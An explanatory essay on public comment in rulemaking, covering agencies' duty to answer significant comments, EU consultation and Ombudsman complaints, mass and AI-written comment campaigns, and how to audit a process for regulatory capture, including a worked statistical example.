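US agencies have a legal duty to respond to significant public comments on proposed rules. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs their rulemaking, requires them to consider comments but does not expressly require a written reply. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that courts long treated replies as part of reasoned decision-making. In 2015 the Supreme Court called replying a procedural duty, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

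A comment is significant, roughly, if it is relevant and accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. Judges sometimes disagree about which comments qualify. Two appeals courts considered the same warning from a New York conservation group about a tax regulation. One held that the Treasury had answered it too briefly, and the other that it was too vague to need an answer.

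Levin thinks the duty is worth its drawbacks. Officials take more care when they know they will have to defend a choice, and they learn from the comments which issues they need to discuss. But the duty also slows them down and gives opponents a way to attack a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily halted an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut air pollution because the agency had not properly answered an industry objection that the plan would no longer be cost-effective if it covered fewer states. Four dissenting justices replied that only one comment in a very large file had raised the point, and ambiguously at best.

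A company with good lawyers has a reason to file as many objections as it can and hope that the agency misses one. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research in which organised interests appeared to be "packing the record" for later lawsuits. It would help to require each comment to begin with a numbered list of the changes it requests.

US agencies can also avoid the duty to answer comments by skipping the comment stage, which the law allows when they have good cause, such as an emergency. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) finds that six science agencies issued 182 of roughly 600 rules without public comment in the first half-year of President Trump's second term. Her employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, campaigns against the administration's science policies, and some of the 182 rules may have qualified for the exception. Still, the duty does little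 to constrain agencies if they can easily choose not to ask for comments.

The European Commission relies more on summaries. The European Ombudsman notes that the Commission's Better Regulation rules provide for broad consultation and an impact assessment before it proposes a law. Afterwards, the Commission publishes a report that groups the responses by theme and outlines how they affected the proposal. Such a report can be read in an hour, but the software association in the example might learn only that some respondents wanted longer deadlines, and it would have little chance of getting a court to require a fuller answer. A government could easily publish both a short summary and the full log.

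People who think the Commission has ignored its consultation rules can complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) covers three such complaints, about proposals on sustainability reporting, migration and farm policy that the Commission had considered urgent. AFP's *Watchdog says rollback of EU green rules rushed, unbalanced* (2025) reports that the Ombudsman found maladministration. On the sustainability proposal, she concluded that the Commission had moved too fast, lacked transparency and let industry influence it too much. If officials can set aside consultation whenever they consider a proposal urgent, the rules should define urgency and require officials to justify the claim in writing beforehand.

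### Love's study of 854 rules

An agency can answer a comment at length without changing the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) compared the comments that agencies cited with changes in the binding text of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. His main result, as reported in Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), is that roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no responsive change to the rule.

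In Love's explanation, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping the policy they wanted. They often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. An auditor who measured influence by counting how often an agency mentioned each group would therefore tend to overestimate the influence of companies with good lawyers.

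The two-thirds figure does not show that agencies ignore the public, because many requests deserve rejection and requests from opposing sides cannot all succeed. Other studies report quite different rates, largely because they count different things. *When Will They Listen?* finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* finds that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of 108 US environmental reviews.

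The last figure looks much better than Love's, but it counts a whole review as changed even if only one comment succeeded. Suppose a review receives 20 comments, each with an independent 5% chance of changing the decision. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agency could truthfully report that comments had changed nearly two-thirds of its decisions, although 95% of the comments had failed.

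*DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a related provision that the agency had changed or added after its proposal. The agency had adopted specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8% of pairs and addressed the commenter's concern in its own words in another 15.8%. It had rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and in the rest the comment and provision merely shared a topic. New provisions were more than twice as likely as amended ones to contain a commenter's phrasing (26.0% against 10.8%), so an auditor with little time should start with provisions that first appear in the final text.

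### Mass campaigns

In July 2026 Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad showed that anyone could inflate the comment totals displayed on regulations.gov, the US government's main site for public comments. The form asked how many people a comment represented, and the site added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public total. When they tested this on a land-management proposal, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that the agency in charge of the site removed the question on 4 September. By then, journalists had written that 500,000 people had commented on a proposal about research grants, when the true number was a little over 164,000.

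In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), Marcum and Paine, who both had to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out that US law does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives. They think a high total can indicate overall support or opposition but can also hide the few comments with useful information. *Lost in the Flood*, an older study of the EPA by Balla, Beck and colleagues, found that the agency gave mass campaigns procedural responses, such as an acknowledgement, but not substantive ones.

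A campaign may have more effect on elected politicians. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator, which includes local elected officials, considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The plan drew tens of thousands of emails in opposition. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology, found that more than 20,000 of them came through CiviClick, a company that runs advocacy campaigns with AI. The board voted seven to five to reject its staff's recommendation, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).

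One changed vote would have tied the board, so the emails could have mattered. But a gas company and other opponents had also campaigned against the plan, and members may have had their own objections. Staff contacted a small sample of the named senders to check whether the emails were authentic, and CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign that used residents identities* (2026) reports that some emails had been sent in people's names without their knowledge or consent. The article also covers campaigners' demand for an investigation into a similar campaign against air regulators.

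### Comments written with AI

Officials used to recognise form letters by their matching text. An AI model can write 20,000 letters that make the same argument in different words, and software that looks for near-identical text will miss most of them.

Looking for signs of AI writing does not solve this, partly because many people with genuine grievances use AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI had written or substantially changed 17.7% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by August 2024. Most of those complainants presumably had a real dispute with a bank. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) also cites research showing that paraphrasing and translation can evade detectors, and that detectors can wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. If a detector wrongly flagged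 only 1.5% of human-written letters, an agency that relied on it would throw out 150 of every 10,000.

A better method is to check whether the sender exists and agrees with the letter. For example, officials might contact 200 randomly chosen senders out of 20,000 and get a reply from every one, with 20 denying that they wrote. The best estimate would then be that 2,000 letters are false, and the true number would probably lie between about 1,200 and 2,800. Officials can publish that estimate, answer the letters' argument once, and avoid presenting the number of letters as a poll.

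Agencies can use AI to group similar arguments, but an official should read a sample of each group and write the answer. Former US officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency that cannot show that a person considered a significant comment would have a weak case that it met the duty Levin describes.

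### A complaint after adoption

The dispute over energy data in the Code of Practice shows how a final text can still be reviewed. Less than three weeks after publication, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, objected that companies could avoid disclosing energy data. He asked the Commission to fix this when it assessed the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

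He can draw a good argument from the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document "known or estimated" energy consumption, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A provider without meter readings can still estimate its energy use from the computing power it used, so missing data is a poor reason for an exemption.

When the Commission would not amend the Code, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman. News of the complaint came on 30 October 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*) and asked for a meeting by 20 March. She wanted to discuss the Commission's refusal to assess individual clauses and how it would decide whether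 to give the Code general validity throughout the EU. That decision would be a natural time to insist on a correction, because approval would give the text the Commission's legal backing.

When the Ombudswoman closed the case in October, she could only encourage the Commission to act, because she cannot change the Code or order others to. Even so, EU institutions followed 78% of the suggestions she made at the end of inquiries in 2025, according to the European Ombudsman, although some of those were probably much easier to accept than this one. Before she closed the case, the Commission had to explain its legal position to someone independent, which it had not needed to do for an ordinary commenter.

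The dispute lasted about 15 months, and the exemption stayed in place throughout. A complaint to the Ombudsman is therefore useful for correcting a legal error but too slow to influence a draft. The Brussels Times reports that complaints have surged with the spread of AI chatbots, which may slow the process further. An internal review with a two-week limit could have dealt with the energy clause before companies signed the Code.

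### Carpenter's test for capture

Participants who lose an argument may suspect that the other side has captured the officials. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* finds that interest groups in US Food and Drug Administration rulemaking were more inclined to call a process captured when they had not achieved their goals. An auditor therefore needs a test for capture that does not depend on who is complaining.

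The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his Harvard colleague David Moss define capture strictly, as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the definition in full. To prove capture under this definition, an auditor has to state the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the move and acted to cause it.

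Stating the public interest is the hardest part, since both sides in a policy dispute usually claim to serve it. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the aims of laws that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For the energy clause, an auditor could use the AI Act's requirement to document consumption. An auditor can also hold officials to their own promises, such as the European Commission's statement that its sustainability proposal was a simplification that would preserve each law's objectives. Checking a rule against existing law misses capture when an industry has already weakened that law, because a rule that follows the weakened law will pass.

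To show a shift, the auditor compares successive drafts with that aim. Position papers, emails and minutes can provide evidence of intent and action. Even strong evidence of all three may leave the cause uncertain. Microsoft and Google asked in identical words for the Code to make checks for discrimination optional, and the next draft weakened those checks, but the chairs may have had their own legal reasons.

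The fact that a rule matches an industry's wishes is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that several generations of research have relied on this kind of correlation. A rule that makes developers protect their models from theft may please every large developer and also serve the public. Officials may have planned it before any company asked, or a company may have persuaded them with good evidence.

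Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. An auditor who finds that an industry influenced three clauses out of 50 can therefore describe those clauses and the evidence for each without declaring the whole process captured. If she can't show intent or cause, she can still report that one group succeeded more often than another.

### An invented audit

In a hypothetical case, a government drafts a code for AI developers and logs 600 requests for changes, 200 from model providers and 400 from civil society. It accepts 60 of the providers' requests (30%) and 80 of civil society's (20%), a gap of ten percentage points.

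To see whether chance could explain such a gap, an auditor calculates its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck. The standard error here is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or about 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and at this point a campaigner could publish the headline "Officials favour industry".

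But some requests are much easier to accept than others. The auditor therefore sorts them by whether accepting them would change what a developer has to do, so correcting a cross-reference is minor and deleting a safety test is major.

| Requests | Providers | Civil society | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 (2.5 to 17.5) |
| Minor | 48 of 120 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 0 (−12.4 to 12.4) |
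| Major | 12 of 80 (15%) | 32 of 280 (11.4%) | 3.6 (−5.1 to 12.2) |

Providers and civil society succeeded equally often with minor requests. For major requests, the gap was 3.6 percentage points, plus or minus 8.7, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the original gap arose because 60% of the providers' requests were minor, compared with 30% of civil society's. With the providers' mix of requests and its own success rates, civil society would have succeeded 28.6% of the time, leaving a gap of 1.4 points.

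These figures do not prove that the officials were fair. The interval for major requests is wide enough to include a serious bias towards providers, or a smaller one towards civil society. With the same success rates, it would take about six times as many major requests for the interval to exclude zero. The calculation also assumes that officials decided each request independently. If one company made 50 of the 80 major requests and officials dealt with them together, the real uncertainty is greater.

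Published research supports sorting requests by size. *When Will They Listen?* finds that comments asking only for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, while substantive comments succeeded at a significantly lower rate. But sorting takes human judgement. Fan and Yao used text-similarity software, which classed 58 heavily discussed EPA requirements as merely edited. Only 15 remained in that category after they read the texts themselves, because a small change in wording can greatly alter what a company must do. Two people should sort the requests without knowing who made them or whether they succeeded.

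In their own audit, Fan and Yao split 29 EPA rules into 12,243 separate requirements, because a single rule can contain hundreds and commenters usually contest particular ones. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues for the same approach because a rule works through individual instructions about what people must, must not or may do. The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others, a gap of 17.5 points. When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. The rules that attracted the most comments may have been the ones the EPA was going to revise most anyway.

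### What the log leaves out

A log contains only the requests people made. In Fan and Yao's study, commenters addressed 684 of the 12,243 requirements, or 5.6%. Some of the rest were probably uncontroversial, but others may have affected people who did not know the rule existed or could not tell which clause concerned them. In the invented audit, a charity with no lawyer might never ask for a right of appeal, and that omission would not lower civil society's success rate. An auditor can look for such gaps by listing the groups a rule affects and noting which made no request.

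Private meetings can distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose that, at dinners before the first draft appeared, providers had persuaded officials to make ten major changes. Adding those to the log would raise the providers' success rate on major requests from 12 of 80 to 22 of 90, or 24.4%. The gap with civil society would grow to 13 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 22.6. Including the ten missing entries would turn an inconclusive result into strong evidence of unequal success. The early meetings might also explain why the providers' logged requests were mostly minor, since they would already have got their major changes.

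A success rate also counts every major request equally. Providers could win only one request and still gain more than everyone else if it removed outside testing. The auditor should therefore read all 44 successful major requests and describe the most important ones in words. She could also add information about each organisation's resources. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes how Carpenter and his co-authors compared comments and changes to US financial rules with each organisation's wealth, political spending and lobbying.

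### Warning signs in published records

An auditor who has no access to private meetings can still compare the documents that officials, companies and advisers publish.

| Warning sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A company's lobbying report or an official's diary lists a meeting that the log omits | The company made requests that nobody else could answer | The meeting concerned another subject |
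| A draft appears late, or just before a holiday, and the comment deadline stays the same | Small organisations could not respond properly | A legal deadline left no time |
| Several advisers leave their declarations blank, or never update them | Officials did not check for conflicts | The advisers have nothing to declare |
| The final text includes a major change that no logged request asked for | Somebody asked for it privately | The drafters found a mistake or took legal advice |
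| A new clause matches a company's position paper word for word | Officials copied it without testing it | Both took the wording from an existing standard |
| Officials give the same reason for rejecting many different requests | Nobody read them closely | The requests all raised one point |

Some of these signs are common even in a well-run process. Most of the revisions in Fan and Yao's study affected requirements that no commenter had addressed, so a change without a matching request is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if the official responsible met a company the week before, left the meeting out of the log and allowed no further comments on the new text.

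The auditor can then ask for the missing documents. A request published on AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents under the EU's access law, seeks the names of the academics and other experts who contributed to the Code of Practice. With such a list, an auditor could check each person's employer and grants, and sort the contributors' requests by who paid them as well as by the stakeholder category they were listed under.
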